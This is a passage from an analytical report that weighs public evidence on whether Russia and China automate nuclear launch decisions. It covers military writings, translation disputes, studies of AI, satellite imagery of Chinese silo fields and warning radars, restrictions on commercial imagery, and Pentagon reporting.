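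Work from 2025 mostly continues in these directions. NIIAA's *Strategy for the Scientific and Technical Development of the ASU Division to 2035* (2025) is the programme of a July conference for builders of military control systems. A designer from NPO Impuls spoke on simulating combat and planning operations in the missile forces' control system. The chief designer of Vympel, a warning-systems firm, presented proposals for a strategic attack warning system. Both spoke in a session that required proof of security clearance. A researcher described decision-support software that the directorate in charge of nuclear warheads already uses. None of these three titles mentions AI, which came up in a separate talk on management decisions. The programme is good evidence of who is working on what, but the titles don't show how much these systems would automate.

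The recent journal articles are further from nuclear weapons. *Analysis of reconnaissance information about enemy objects using artificial intelligence technologies* (Kuklin, 2025) comes from an artillery academy and deals with finding mobile targets in time to hit them. *Methodology for assessing risks of artificial intelligence technologies application* (Nikolaev and Abramov) considers what could go wrong when headquarters use AI for analysis. Both fit the pattern that CNAS (2024) found in Russian military writing, where AI sorts data and advises commanders and the war in Ukraine has drawn attention to drones.

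### What the authors write about launch

There is little open literature on launch itself. Saltini describes public Russian discussion of AI in command and control as very limited. Her table of each nuclear power's sources on AI includes official documents for the other four states but only experts for Russia. The Russian entry closest to launch is a possible use of AI for "semi-automatic launch order transmission". This concerns only how an order is sent, and the direct link to the launchers in Russia's newer command system does not require AI.

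The evidence on early warning is better because one passage describes an actual event. Shakirov quotes an account in which Russian equipment detected a missile launch, and staff then analysed the missile's flight and made the final decision on whether the detection was valid. The Knowt notes attribute the account to the head of Russia's main missile-warning centre and identify the launch as a North Korean one in March 2022. The account suggests that operators do more than comment on a warning, a point that Ryabikhin's description of the system left open. But a single North Korean missile probably gave them more time and less reason to panic than an attack on Moscow would.

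According to the notes, the military authors Shakirov discusses broadly agree that no level of AI should remove people from the control of nuclear weapons. Karakaev, the missile forces' commander, reportedly described the system that delivers combat orders as automated but not automatic, and rejected the idea that AI would replace duty crews. If the notes preserve his wording, he was using the Soviet standard's distinction, so this statement is much clearer than his 2011 remark about Perimeter. Stefanovich is less categorical in the notes: he accepts that people are in control now, but considers a fully automated retaliatory strike technically feasible and thinks the idea could return if relations between the nuclear powers deteriorated quickly.

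The agreement among these authors is weaker evidence than it looks, since an officer who favoured an automatic trigger would have trouble getting an article cleared for publication. Most of them are also writing about what ought to happen, but Khalin, who helped upgrade the reserve command post in the Urals, was describing equipment he had worked on when he wrote that it had an automatic mode.

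## Chinese military textbooks and technical papers

Analysts of China have no insider like Khalin to consult, so they depend on published texts, which range from assessments for the country's leaders to magazine articles by junior staff. Attributing a sentence to "Chinese military writings" hides this range, although the author's position often matters more than the wording.

### Which texts carry authority

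Documents from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, carry the most authority. *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, a summary on the British government's website, lists six levels of Chinese nuclear guidance described by the scholars John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai: the basic military guideline, nuclear policy, nuclear strategy, deterrence theory, applied principles and operational regulations. The regulations would come closest to showing who or what must act before a missile launch, but outsiders hardly ever see such documents. *Xi Jinping's Thoughts on China's Nuclear Weapons* (Kulacki and Rust 2024) discusses a rare source from the top leadership, a speech that Xi gave to the missile force in December 2012.

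The best-known book is *The Science of Military Strategy*. The Academy of Military Science, the armed forces' main research body, published an edition in December 2013, its first since 2001. Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, later met some of its authors. He reports in *Chinese Military Strategy* (2017) that they wrote it over 18 months for the political leadership and the rest of the defence establishment. The National Defense University publishes its own editions under the same title, most recently in 2020, to teach officers. If a citation omits the publisher and year, readers can therefore mistake a lecturer's view for the academy's.

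*The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* (2004) is a restricted textbook for officers of China's missile force, then called the Second Artillery. The Arms Control Association's *Chickens Talking With Ducks* describes it as classified and part of a series meant to standardise military training. The book does not question China's nuclear policy and repeatedly states that the leadership decides it. Its secrecy makes it a better guide to how the force expected to operate, but it does not determine when China would use nuclear weapons.

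| Text | Authors and readers | Best use as evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Military Commission guidelines and regulations | The high command, for the forces | Actual policy and procedure | Outsiders rarely see them |
| *The Science of Military Strategy*, academy editions | Researchers, for leaders and the defence establishment | Options that strategists consider acceptable | The academy neither announces policy nor assesses equipment |
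| *The Science of Military Strategy*, university editions | Teachers, for officers | What officers learn | Readers confuse them with the academy's editions |
| *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* | Military authors, for missile officers | How the force expected to fight in 2004 | Older than most of today's silos and warning satellites |
| Service newspapers | Officers and editors, for the troops | What the leadership wants officers to study | Much exhortation |
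| University engineering papers | Academics and students, for other specialists | Problems that people are working on | Usually no link to a system in service |

This order reflects authority over policy, not knowledge of equipment. An engineer at a radar institute may know far more about warning software than any strategist in Beijing, but be unable to publish that knowledge. Kulacki (2024) writes in *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article* that a Chinese colleague from the nuclear weapons laboratory once warned him that "people who know don't publish", and that people who publish don't know.

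### From a paper to a warning centre

An engineering paper shows that somebody found a problem worth studying and was free to publish the result. In an invented example, two lecturers at a military university train a neural network to tell warheads from decoys and report 97% accuracy on simulated radar tracks. Before a warning centre could use the network, someone would have to test it on real radar data, pay a manufacturer to build it into its warning system, install it and persuade officers to rely on it. The paper is evidence only that the work has begun. The lecturers would probably have published it whether or not the armed forces wanted the network, so it should barely change an analyst's estimate of what the warning centres use.

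Some technical papers reveal more. *Lost in translation* (Kulacki, 2006) describes an article by a technician at a Chinese electronics institute about an American test of a laser against a satellite. The technician compared the American optics with Chinese equipment in enough detail to suggest that China had already tested similar technology by April 1999. The Pentagon's report for 2000 identified no specific Chinese programme. The comparison with Chinese hardware was the useful evidence, because many Chinese authors wrote about antisatellite lasers without any sign that China had one.

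Purchasing records are a better guide to what the forces intend to use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied 2,857 contract notices for military AI from 2023 and 2024. A contract shows that a unit meant to buy something, but not that the product worked or that anyone connected it to nuclear command. Even with such records, it is difficult to establish how far either the Chinese or the American military has progressed with AI, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024).

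### A sentence from 2013

On page 175, the academy's 2013 book says China can launch missiles quickly, before an enemy's warheads arrive and explode, if the prerequisites are in place, the launch is necessary, and China has definitely established that an enemy has fired nuclear missiles at it. According to the book, this would be consistent with the pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and would save Chinese missiles from destruction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2015) prints the Chinese text beside Kulacki's translation.

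The passage does not specify who would confirm the attack, what evidence they would need or whether a computer could do any of this work. It provides evidence about the timing of a launch but almost none about automation. Elsewhere, the book recommends that China strengthen command and control and build strategic early warning and a rapid response, so these were evidently still goals in 2013.

The main verb in the passage is *ke*, which, like the English "can", may express ability or permission. When Kulacki asked the authors, they told him they meant permission. In their view, launching on warning would not break China's pledge. They were not claiming that China had the technology to do it or announcing a plan to do it.

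Western summaries, including some from Kulacki's organisation, had already made the sentence stronger. Kulacki (2015), in *China's Nuclear Forces Feeling U.S. Pressure*, wrote that Chinese planners "intend" to counter the American threat with warning systems that would permit launch on warning. A UCS web page, *China's Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, went further, stating that the army "plans to implement" some version of hair-trigger alert, which means keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes. The next report was titled *China's Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (Kulacki 2016), though UCS's summary claimed only that pressure for a change was building. By March 2016, NTI's *China's Military Wants to Put Its Nukes on a Hair Trigger* (2016) described the military as asking for missiles it could launch "immediately upon detecting" an attack.

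Each of these versions presents a permission as a wish or a plan, although none uses the word "will", and the brief ones leave out the conditions. The 2016 report also drew on other Chinese military sources, so its stronger wording may have had some support. Kulacki concluded in 2017 that his original report was accurate. It does seem accurate that Chinese strategists considered launch on warning acceptable, but the authors' explanation does not support the claim that the army planned to adopt it.

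The authors also recommend keeping opponents guessing about the size and timing of Chinese retaliation, which could suggest that they left the passage vague on purpose. They told Kulacki that they had not considered its effect on foreign readers, but he is a foreigner himself, so they may have wanted to keep him guessing too.

The 2013 passage matters more now than when it appeared, because China has since gained at least rudimentary versions of the sensors and forces it would need. The new evidence comes from those satellites and silos, and quoting the passage again adds nothing to it.

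### Kulacki's criticisms and the replies

Kulacki's best example of a mistranslation concerns antisatellite weapons. In March 2005, the US Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center quoted a translated Chinese article in which China "will" follow foreign satellite technology while actively developing antisatellite systems. Kulacki found that the original, by three instructors at an army missile academy, used *ying*, which means "should". The American translators had also turned "arms control" into "military use of space" and dropped a final phrase about deciding on a response in time. The instructors were recommending that China prepare such weapons while watching the progress of arms control, but the translation made them seem to describe a programme already under way.

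Kulacki also objects to the analysts' choice of sources. The Pentagon's reports on China for 2003 and 2004 mentioned a "parasite satellite" that could attach itself to another satellite and destroy it. Kulacki traced the story through two Hong Kong newspapers to the personal website of Hong Chaofei, a military enthusiast in a small town in Anhui province. Hong had also claimed that China would attack Britain, France and Russia if it detected an American nuclear launch. Hong later cited American concern about Chinese killer satellites as proof that his story was true.

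Nuclear texts have caused similar trouble. In January 2011, the Japanese agency Kyodo reported that China's military was considering a pre-emptive nuclear attack in a crisis. The agency's "internal document" was apparently the 2004 textbook, according to Arms Control Wonk's *China and No First Use* (2011). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Nuclear Threshold and No First-Use* says the relevant section concerns lowering the threshold for *threatening* to use nuclear weapons. Kulacki (2014) translated the whole section and deliberately kept its ambiguities. The section covers how China, under sustained conventional attack by a superior enemy, might try to stop the attacks by naming targets or holding launch exercises.

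Kyodo's version was a serious misreading, but readers had some reason to worry, because such a threat would work against a conventional attacker only if that attacker doubted China's no-first-use pledge.

Critics argue that Kulacki and like-minded analysts trust Chinese texts too much. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2019) contends that Beijing and Moscow protect their nuclear command arrangements with "lies and disinformation", as the Soviet Union did when it promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Pacific Forum's *Nuclear Disinformation, or Reassuring Policy?*, by a former American military attaché in China, raises a similar suspicion about the 2004 textbook. The attaché had very rarely obtained a top-secret Chinese document while in that post, but later counted about eight original copies of the textbook around Washington.

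These articles do not rebut his corrections of particular translations or show that *ying* means "will". The argument about deception is strongest for public promises, which are easy to make. It is weaker for a manual that has to train missile officers, since false procedures would confuse them. A forged or specially edited copy could avoid that problem, and the number of copies in Washington is a reason to consider that possibility. But leaks through bookshops are a simpler explanation for those copies, because Chinese-language booksellers outside China have sold the book. If the texts were deceptive, analysts would also have to stop using the alarming passages in them as evidence.

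Full translations are probably the best practical way to counter selective quotation. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute has published English translations of both *PLA's Science of Military Strategy (2013)* and the 2020 edition. Readers can now check the text around a quoted sentence, although those who don't read Chinese must still trust the translator's choice of verbs.

### Saalman's study of February 2026

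Saalman (2026) surveyed Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons as part of a three-country comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. Her Chinese sources include government white papers, the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, university studies, technical journals and company material. The 2020 book contains few concrete details about nuclear command. Her account of the command system's structure relies largely on a non-Chinese source, a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute.

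Saalman describes a growing network of early-warning radars and satellites, and reasons that AI would help the missile force sift the data. She reports that CASIC, a state missile manufacturer, had begun work by 2015 on deep learning and sensors to combine data from several radars. The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the path of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre in flight. Her survey also includes a 2020 contract in which the Strategic Support Force, then the military's space and cyber branch, reportedly ordered an AI-based "early warning platform". The name is easy to misread, because the platform warns of cyberattacks rather than missile attacks.

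Her examples of decision support are mostly general military projects. The army gave a contract to 4Paradigm, which advertises an automated machine-learning platform for decision-making. A military university has used AI to run simulated battles whose results "assist human decision-making". Strategic Support Force researchers connected an experimental system to two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark. These systems might one day help a nuclear commander, but none of the examples shows software recommending a nuclear response.

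Saalman cites the American report's judgment that a nuclear order would most likely go directly from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint headquarters that run conventional campaigns. That route could involve any degree of automation. The academics she quotes disagree about the effects of AI. A 2018 study from Tsinghua University suggested that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information, but could also expose mobile missiles and push leaders towards striking first. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University expected more reliable warning and fewer misjudgments. A former head of a cyberspace research centre worried that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would leave people doubting the systems' decisions in an emergency.

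Saalman acknowledges that information about the exact role of AI in a weapon is not always available. The Biden-Xi agreement uses the phrase "human control", but she cannot establish what China means by it or at which stages of a nuclear decision it would apply. Even so, she argues that technical, media and industry reports make the three countries easier to compare.

Her executive summary makes stronger claims than her evidence supports. Under a heading about AI in nuclear systems, it states that China "has integrated" decision-making and situational awareness in radars, warning platforms and two bombers, but in the chapter she writes that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion". The summary also lists precision guidance as integrated in the DF-26 missile, while the chapter explains only that AI pattern recognition would improve the missile's precision. Someone who read only the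 summary could easily think that China already has capabilities the chapter describes as plausible.

### Yuan's brief of May 2026

In *China and AI-Military Integration*, Yuan (2026) calls his work for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network a preliminary assessment. He relies more than Saalman does on the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, and on defence and foreign-policy journals. One of his sources, a 2022 newspaper article, urges the military to bring AI into command decisions faster. Another, from a defence technology journal the same year, analyses the *potential* use of AI in nuclear combat systems.

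Yuan finds that Chinese authors expect AI to process data more quickly, give commanders a better view of the battlefield, speed up decisions and improve war games. They also fear that an enemy could corrupt a system's training data so that it misidentifies what it detects. They still have little trust in AI and emphasise human intervention in nuclear command, partly because AI can make errors that nobody can explain and because leaders with less time may miscalculate. Yuan also reports some consensus among Chinese experts that no nuclear state clearly intends to apply AI or autonomous systems to its nuclear weapons.

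Chinese leaders might use AI in command even if they have little trust in it, because they may trust their generals less. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to guard against disloyalty. This is an American inference about Chinese leaders' motives.

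Yuan could not establish how far China has gone in bringing AI into its nuclear command system. He reports "scant information" on the subject and no detailed public discussion of China's own work. The evidence he found concerns peripheral areas that are connected to nuclear command or form part of it. Yet in his recommendations he writes that the PLA is learning from other powers about "introducing and integrating" AI in its nuclear command, which could suggest that integration has begun. A footnote to his account of how Beijing sees American military AI reads only "Chinese sources here", so readers cannot check the sources for that passage.

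Yuan cites Saalman, Saalman cites *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023), and at least four Chinese works appear in both sets of notes, so the agreement between these studies is not independent confirmation. Together they are good evidence of what Chinese academics and officers discuss in public, but very weak evidence of what the warning centres or launch units use.

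### What reaches foreign readers

Foreign researchers can see only part of what Chinese authors publish, and that part is shrinking. In 2006 Kulacki could search more than 10 million books, articles and other documents in the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, an online archive, and download articles for a small fee. By 2024 he was reporting that new regulations had reduced foreigners' access to Chinese publications and that a new espionage law discouraged knowledgeable Chinese analysts from meeting with foreigners. A foreign researcher who finds no paper on automatic launch cannot tell whether nobody wrote one, censors blocked its publication, or foreign users cannot access it.

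Translators and journalists then select from what remains. In 2024 a New York Times article about a possible shift in Chinese nuclear doctrine quoted two sentences on strategic deterrence by Chen Jiaqi. Kulacki found that Chen had worked with graduate students in a school that was once a logistics institute. Chen's two-page piece mentioned nuclear weapons only in passing and appeared in a magazine on defence industry conversion, next to an article on monitoring temperature and humidity in ordnance stores. The quoted sentences were real, but the piece was very weak evidence of Chinese nuclear strategy.

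Many Chinese authors are also writing about the United States. When Kulacki searched the archive for "antisatellite", he found more than 1,500 articles published since 1994, many of which summarized or commented on American reports. In 2001 an American commission on space security quoted a line about attacking the US space system from a Chinese essay as a sign of Chinese plans. Most of the essay was about American military weaknesses unrelated to space, such as recruiting problems. Its author was a junior officer who had taken his list of weaknesses from American sources, so the commission was reading concerns that were originally American.

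The same can easily happen with nuclear command. Saalman notes that American systems feature prominently in Chinese scientific papers, and Yuan cites a 2025 article devoted to America's military AI. Chinese grammar adds to the risk because sentences often need no stated subject. Even in his corrected version of the antisatellite quotation, Kulacki had to supply the word "China" in brackets. Suppose a Chinese paper followed a paragraph about US Strategic Command with the sentence "Uses AI to fuse warning data and generate response options." The sentence would describe an American system, but a translator who saw only that sentence and supplied "China" as the subject could make it read as a Chinese plan.

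## Satellite imagery and what it cannot show

Chinese and Russian authors often describe equipment that may never have been built. Satellite photographs can show whether it exists if it is large and above ground. By the end of July 2021, private researchers had used commercial images to find two fields of suspected Chinese missile silos. Good Authority noted that they needed no high-level security clearance to do this. The images are the best public evidence that the silos exist, but they reveal very little about who or what would launch the missiles.

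### What a satellite measures

A satellite image's resolution is the width of ground that each pixel covers. The most common type of inflatable shelter over the Chinese sites covered about 4,125 square metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*. Such a shelter fills about 460 pixels at 3-metre resolution and about 40 at 10 metres. A silo hole six metres across would fill about three pixels at 3-metre resolution and less than one at 10 metres. An analyst can therefore find shelters in fairly coarse images but needs much finer ones to recognise a silo.

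Finer images usually cover less ground. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) says a high-resolution image covers 30 square miles, so it would take more than 120,000 of them to cover China once. The American firm Planet photographs most of the world's land almost daily at a coarser resolution of about 3 metres, which makes it possible to search for undiscovered sites.

The time between images, called the revisit time, limits which activities an analyst can notice. Army Technology's *Korla's Activity* describes 200 images that the firm BlackSky took of a Chinese test site between 24 April and 9 June 2022, covering all daylight hours. An analyst found more activity around solar noon at what outsiders suspect is an antisatellite laser. Weekly images taken at the same hour could not have revealed this daily pattern.

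Ordinary cameras also need daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud, and it can penetrate some fabrics. In July 2021 the firm Capella Space imaged one of the Chinese domes by radar, and analysts could make out the frame of its airlock and signs of activity in the centre, but not much more. Thermal infrared sensors measure heat, which can show that a building is in use, but their images are usually less detailed than ordinary photographs.

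Analysts date the start of construction to the period between the last image without a structure and the first image with it, and that gap can be long. In *Possible ICBM Modernization Underway at Sundian*, LaFoy could only date the start of work on four large sheds at an old missile base to between February 2016 and November 2017. Frequent images narrow the gap, but analysts still have to examine them. Lewis and Eveleth first said construction at their site had started after February 2021, then found that they had overlooked work from March 2020.

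### From a shape to a function

A white dome in a desert could cover almost anything. The Federation of American Scientists compares the Chinese domes to those over indoor tennis courts. Analysts work out a dome's purpose by matching it to a site whose purpose they already know.

Analysts identified China's silo fields by matching them to features seen at earlier sites, starting with Wuzhai, a missile test site where a solid building of 32 by 66 metres covered a silo until December 2017. Similar buildings then appeared at Jilantai, where China's missile force trains. Analysts could see the curved sections that form a silo's walls there, and a hole six metres wide inside a shallower one about 15 metres wide. In early 2021 China put inflatable domes over ten more sites at Jilantai, so anyone who later found the same domes elsewhere had good reason to suspect silos.

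If analysts had misidentified Jilantai, they would have misidentified every field they matched to it, so the later fields did not independently confirm one another. A match is much stronger when several unrelated features agree, such as the shape of the excavation, the spacing and the roads. Even at Jilantai, some structures remain uncertain. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *New Silo Type Built at 1st Test and Training District in Jilantai* describes a launch system that may hold several missiles in separate cells, but it calls the imagery inconclusive.

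### The silo fields of 2021

Decker Eveleth, an incoming student at the Middlebury Institute in California, found the first field near Yumen in Gansu province. He and his colleague Jeffrey Lewis had spent weeks examining commercial satellite photographs, according to a Washington Post story of 30 June 2021 (republished in Anchorage Daily News, 2021). They counted 120 sites across about 700 square miles, each roughly 3 kilometres from its nearest neighbour. Some older images showed a circular excavation before a shelter covered it. They also saw partly buried buildings that might be launch control centres, each with trenches running to ten silos.

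On 26 July the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reported about 110 more silos near Hami. On 12 August the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute disclosed a third field, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* gives an initial count of at least 29 silos there, 13 of them under domes.

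The evidence for Ordos was weaker at first. Lee's *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site* used free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. No missile unit was publicly known to be nearby, so Lee relied on the spacing, the excavations and the domes, and wrote only that it was "likely" a silo site. By late 2021, the Federation of American Scientists had counted about 300 apparent silos in the three fields.

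China neither confirmed nor denied the discoveries. The state-owned tabloid Global Times reported that some people in China thought the sites might be foundations for wind turbines, according to Arise News. Some Chinese wind farms do have similar spacing, but in sharper images the Federation of American Scientists found that the structures there were much smaller and looked quite different. It also saw signs of turbines between the silos at Yumen, but some American silos have turbines nearby too.

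The wind-farm explanation is no longer plausible. The strongest evidence against it came when the shelters came down. By late 2021 China had removed more than 40, at least 29 of them at Yumen. Each uncovered site there had what looked like a silo hatch on a raised mound, a few small buildings and an access road with turns wide enough for a missile transporter. Kristensen and Korda (2021) also cited apparent confirmations by American officials.

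Decoys were harder to rule out. China protected its DF-5 missiles by digging many shallow holes and disguising them as silos, according to an earlier history of its missile programme that Lewis and Eveleth quote. The hatches, roads and apparent control centres at Yumen are far more than a shallow fake would need, so most of the sites are probably real silos.

Even real silos can be empty. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so that Soviet planners would not know which ones to hit. Lewis leaned strongly towards thinking that China was planning a similar shell game, while Eveleth was neutral. The close, regular spacing of the silos at Yumen resembles the American plan more than it does China's older missile bases.

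The New York Times' *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China* (2021) suggested that China had clearly built the silos to be discovered, perhaps as a costly negotiating ploy. Their visibility is weak evidence that China wanted them found, because nobody could hide construction on that scale in open desert. The domes over the silos hid some details from satellites, but they also protected fresh concrete from sandstorms and from winter temperatures below −25°C.

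Public satellite images have not established how many of China's silos hold missiles. A satellite might photograph a loading operation, as one apparently did at Jilantai in the summer of 2021, but a closed hatch looks the same whether or not the silo holds a missile. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) still listed the number of silos that China would load as an uncertainty in its projections. The Pentagon has since judged that China has loaded some of the silos to support an early-warning counterstrike.

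### Warning radars and satellites

Radars that warn of missile attack are easier to interpret than silos because their shape and direction are closely tied to their function. A large phased-array radar steers its beam electronically from a fixed face and usually covers about 120 degrees, so an analyst who can see which way the face points can draw that sector on a map. Defense News did this for a new radar in Shandong province, which China built sometime between November 2019 and February 2022. It points north-east, so it could give warning of launches from both Koreas, most of Japan and parts of Russia.

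The Earth's curvature limits a radar's range. However powerful the radar is, it can't detect a missile 1,000 kilometres up until the missile is within about 3,400 kilometres, measured along the ground. Whether it could detect a warhead at that distance depends on its power and software, which a photograph doesn't reveal. The fan-shaped coverage areas that outsiders draw on maps of Russian radars therefore show direction more reliably than range.

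Chinese media covered one radar station without giving its location, but the Taiwanese analyst Joseph Wen identified it as the one at Jiamusi, which China built before 2011, according to the EurAsian Times.

It is harder to tell whether a radar is working. As of August 2026, Google Earth's most recent image of the new Russian radar at Olenegorsk dates from 2021 and shows a largely complete building. A Ukrainian drone attack in May 2024 appears to have damaged both radars at Armavir in southern Russia, but outsiders do not know whether they are working again.

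Most evidence about warning satellites comes from tracking their orbits rather than photographing them. Russia's Tundra satellites follow elongated orbits that keep them high above the northern hemisphere for hours at a time. The full system is supposed to have ten satellites, and four were working in January 2024. An outside estimate in December 2025 put the number at perhaps one, because the others seemed to have stopped making the regular corrections that keep a satellite in its intended orbit.

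Within two weeks, other observers had shown that the same satellites might still be working. The highest points of four satellites' orbits had stayed above nearly the same longitudes, and around September 2025 all four had begun drifting west together, which looks like a planned manoeuvre. One observer had also picked up radio activity consistent with normal operations. Russia's older warning satellites watched for missiles against the blackness of space and had to hold their positions carefully. Tundra satellites apparently look straight down at the Earth, so a missed orbit correction may matter less. The analyst who made the December estimate accepted that it may have been premature but was not fully convinced by the objections.

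This disagreement was only about whether the satellites worked, and outsiders can learn even less from tracking data about what the sensors can see. Hendrickx's *EKS* could describe Tundra's design fairly well only because other sources exist, including a picture and at least three drawings that the developer released without naming the satellite. China's presumed warning satellites stay above fixed points on the equator, where each can see about two-fifths of the globe. China has described them as tests of communications technology, so outsiders must also infer their purpose.

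### Where the pictures stop

The table applies these methods to the five steps of a nuclear launch. At every step, imagery can show equipment but not the rules for using it.

| Step | What outsiders can observe | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Radar sites, the direction they face, satellites' orbits | How well the sensors work, and often whether they are on |
| Assessing | The buildings and antennas of a warning centre | What the software does with a signal, and whether an operator can stop a warning |
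| Deciding | Entrances to command bunkers | Who may order a launch, and any authority given in advance |
| Transmitting | Masts, antennas, cable trenches before workers fill them | Whether an officer has to approve or pass on each order |
| Launching | Silos, hatches, apparent control centres | Whether a crew must act, and whether anyone has armed an automatic trigger |

Photographs of the trenches at Yumen, like those of the invented Northern and Southern command posts, cannot show whether officers or a computer would send a launch order. Even if the trenches do carry cables from each control centre to ten silos, an order could travel along them after two officers turned keys or after a computer in another province sent a code.

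Alert levels are only partly visible in satellite imagery. When a country raises its alert level, mobile launchers may leave their garages and submarines may put to sea, but a missile in a silo can go on alert without anything moving outside.

China's silos would suit either riding out an attack or launching on warning of one, so images of them do not show which it plans to do. Suppose China hid 12 missiles among the 120 silos at Yumen. An attacker who wanted to be sure of destroying them would have to hit all 120 silos, and because the silos are 3 kilometres apart, each would probably need its own warhead. This would help a country that intended to ride out an attack. But silos also suit launch on warning, because the missiles can stay permanently connected to power and communications, ready to launch within minutes.

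Knowing how many silos hold missiles would help to decide between these explanations. If nearly all of them did, a shell game would be much less likely, though China could still plan to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Regular truck movements between silos would make a shell game more likely. Neither observation would be evidence of automation, since people or machines could give the launch order under either plan. The Federation of American Scientists cautioned in 2021 that even a large number of silos might not mean that China's leaders had changed the role of their nuclear forces.

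### Underground, on the move and out of fashion

The most important parts of a command system are often underground. Ryabikhin writes that four identical shifts staff the Russian missile forces' central command post, which is in contact with almost 6,000 officers on duty across the force. A satellite image of the ground above the bunker could not confirm either number.

Satellite images show tunnel entrances and heaps of excavated soil near Hami, and large complexes with three parallel tubes set into trenches near both Hami and Ordos. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that the tubes might be for storing missile parts or warheads, or for a command bunker, but said it had no evidence for either use. This caution was sensible, since a well-known American estimate once credited China with thousands of warheads, largely because of the length of its tunnels.

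Satellite images show signs of buried cable only while the trench is open or the marks from digging remain, and even then an analyst may be unable to tell a communications line from a power line. Mobile command posts are even harder to identify, because a convoy can wait in a garage until a satellite has passed and its vehicles may look like any other military trucks. Images that show no command vehicles are therefore very weak evidence that there are none.

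China also hides its work. In the 1970s and 1980s it put camouflage nets and large rectangular covers over silo construction, according to declassified American reports. Workers can put up or remove the domes it uses now in a couple of days, so a satellite that passes once a week could miss the brief period when a site is uncovered.

Analysts can also miss sites when they search for ones that resemble those they have already found. Faust (2022), in *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields*, proposed using the characteristics of the three known fields to search for others. This is an efficient way to find a fourth field like the first three, but it could easily miss one with different spacing and no domes. China had already changed the shelters at Ordos from rectangular to round. The Federation of American Scientists similarly warned about confirmation bias because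 there might be relevant sites that nobody had spotted.

### When companies withhold images

Researchers can use commercial images only if companies release them. Since 1992, American imaging satellites have needed a government licence that allows Washington to order companies to withhold images for national security, a power known as shutter control. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the government has never formally used this power. In October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. More recently, officials have relied on asking companies to withhold images.

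In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to the unclassified commercial satellite images that the US government buys. Kovalenko (2025), in *Maxar Restores Access to Satellite Images for Ukraine*, reported the end of the suspension on 12 March.

A much longer restriction followed in 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran. On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf region by four days. Five days later it extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold these images indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported that the US government had asked every satellite imagery provider to do the same. Vantor, formerly Maxar, also limited access but said it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request.

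SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported that the restoration was still partial in November, when an open-source analyst and a journalist described the restrictions. The House Intelligence Committee has asked for a new plan to regulate imagery companies that work with the government.

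The official reason was that Iran might use the pictures to choose targets, which could justify a short delay. Sam Lair, a researcher at the centre where Lewis and Eveleth did their work, told the Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay would solve that problem. He suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassment. Early images had shown more damage to American bases than the government had acknowledged, and had helped journalists establish that an American strike had probably hit a school.

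None of these restrictions was aimed at Chinese silos or Russian radars. But the discovery at Yumen depended on near-daily images from Planet, so one company's decision to withhold images could matter a great deal. During the war, Chinese firms quickly offered images of places that American companies had stopped showing, but they would be much less likely to do so for their own country's missile bases. If American companies withheld images of western China, researchers could still try to buy detailed ones from European firms such as Airbus. They could also use the free Sentinel-2 images, which were sharp enough for Lee to recognise the domes near Ordos but too coarse to identify a silo hatch.

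## Pentagon reports on China's nuclear forces

Commercial satellites cannot show whether a closed silo holds a missile. The US government also has spies, intercepted messages and better satellites. Each year the Pentagon publishes some of the government's conclusions in a report to Congress, usually called the China Military Power Report. Outside analysts depend heavily on this report, although it seldom gives the evidence for its statements about nuclear forces.

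### From a secret assessment to a public sentence

Section 1202 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2000 requires the secretary of defense to deliver the report in classified and unclassified versions. The secretary's office publishes the unclassified version without naming its writers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2022) lists its own cost as about $178,000, nearly all of it for the department's labour, so the figure can hardly include the cost of collecting the intelligence.

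A single sentence in a public Pentagon report may summarize a much longer classified argument. In a hypothetical example, US intelligence records a phone call in which a Chinese officer complains about loading missiles, an agent obtains a delivery schedule, and a satellite photographs one missile going into one silo. The classified report could describe all three sources and explain how far to trust each. The public report could not mention the call, because China would look for the officer and change its telephones, so it might read only "China has likely loaded these silos." Readers would not know whether "likely" was based on all three sources or only on the schedule, which someone might have forged.

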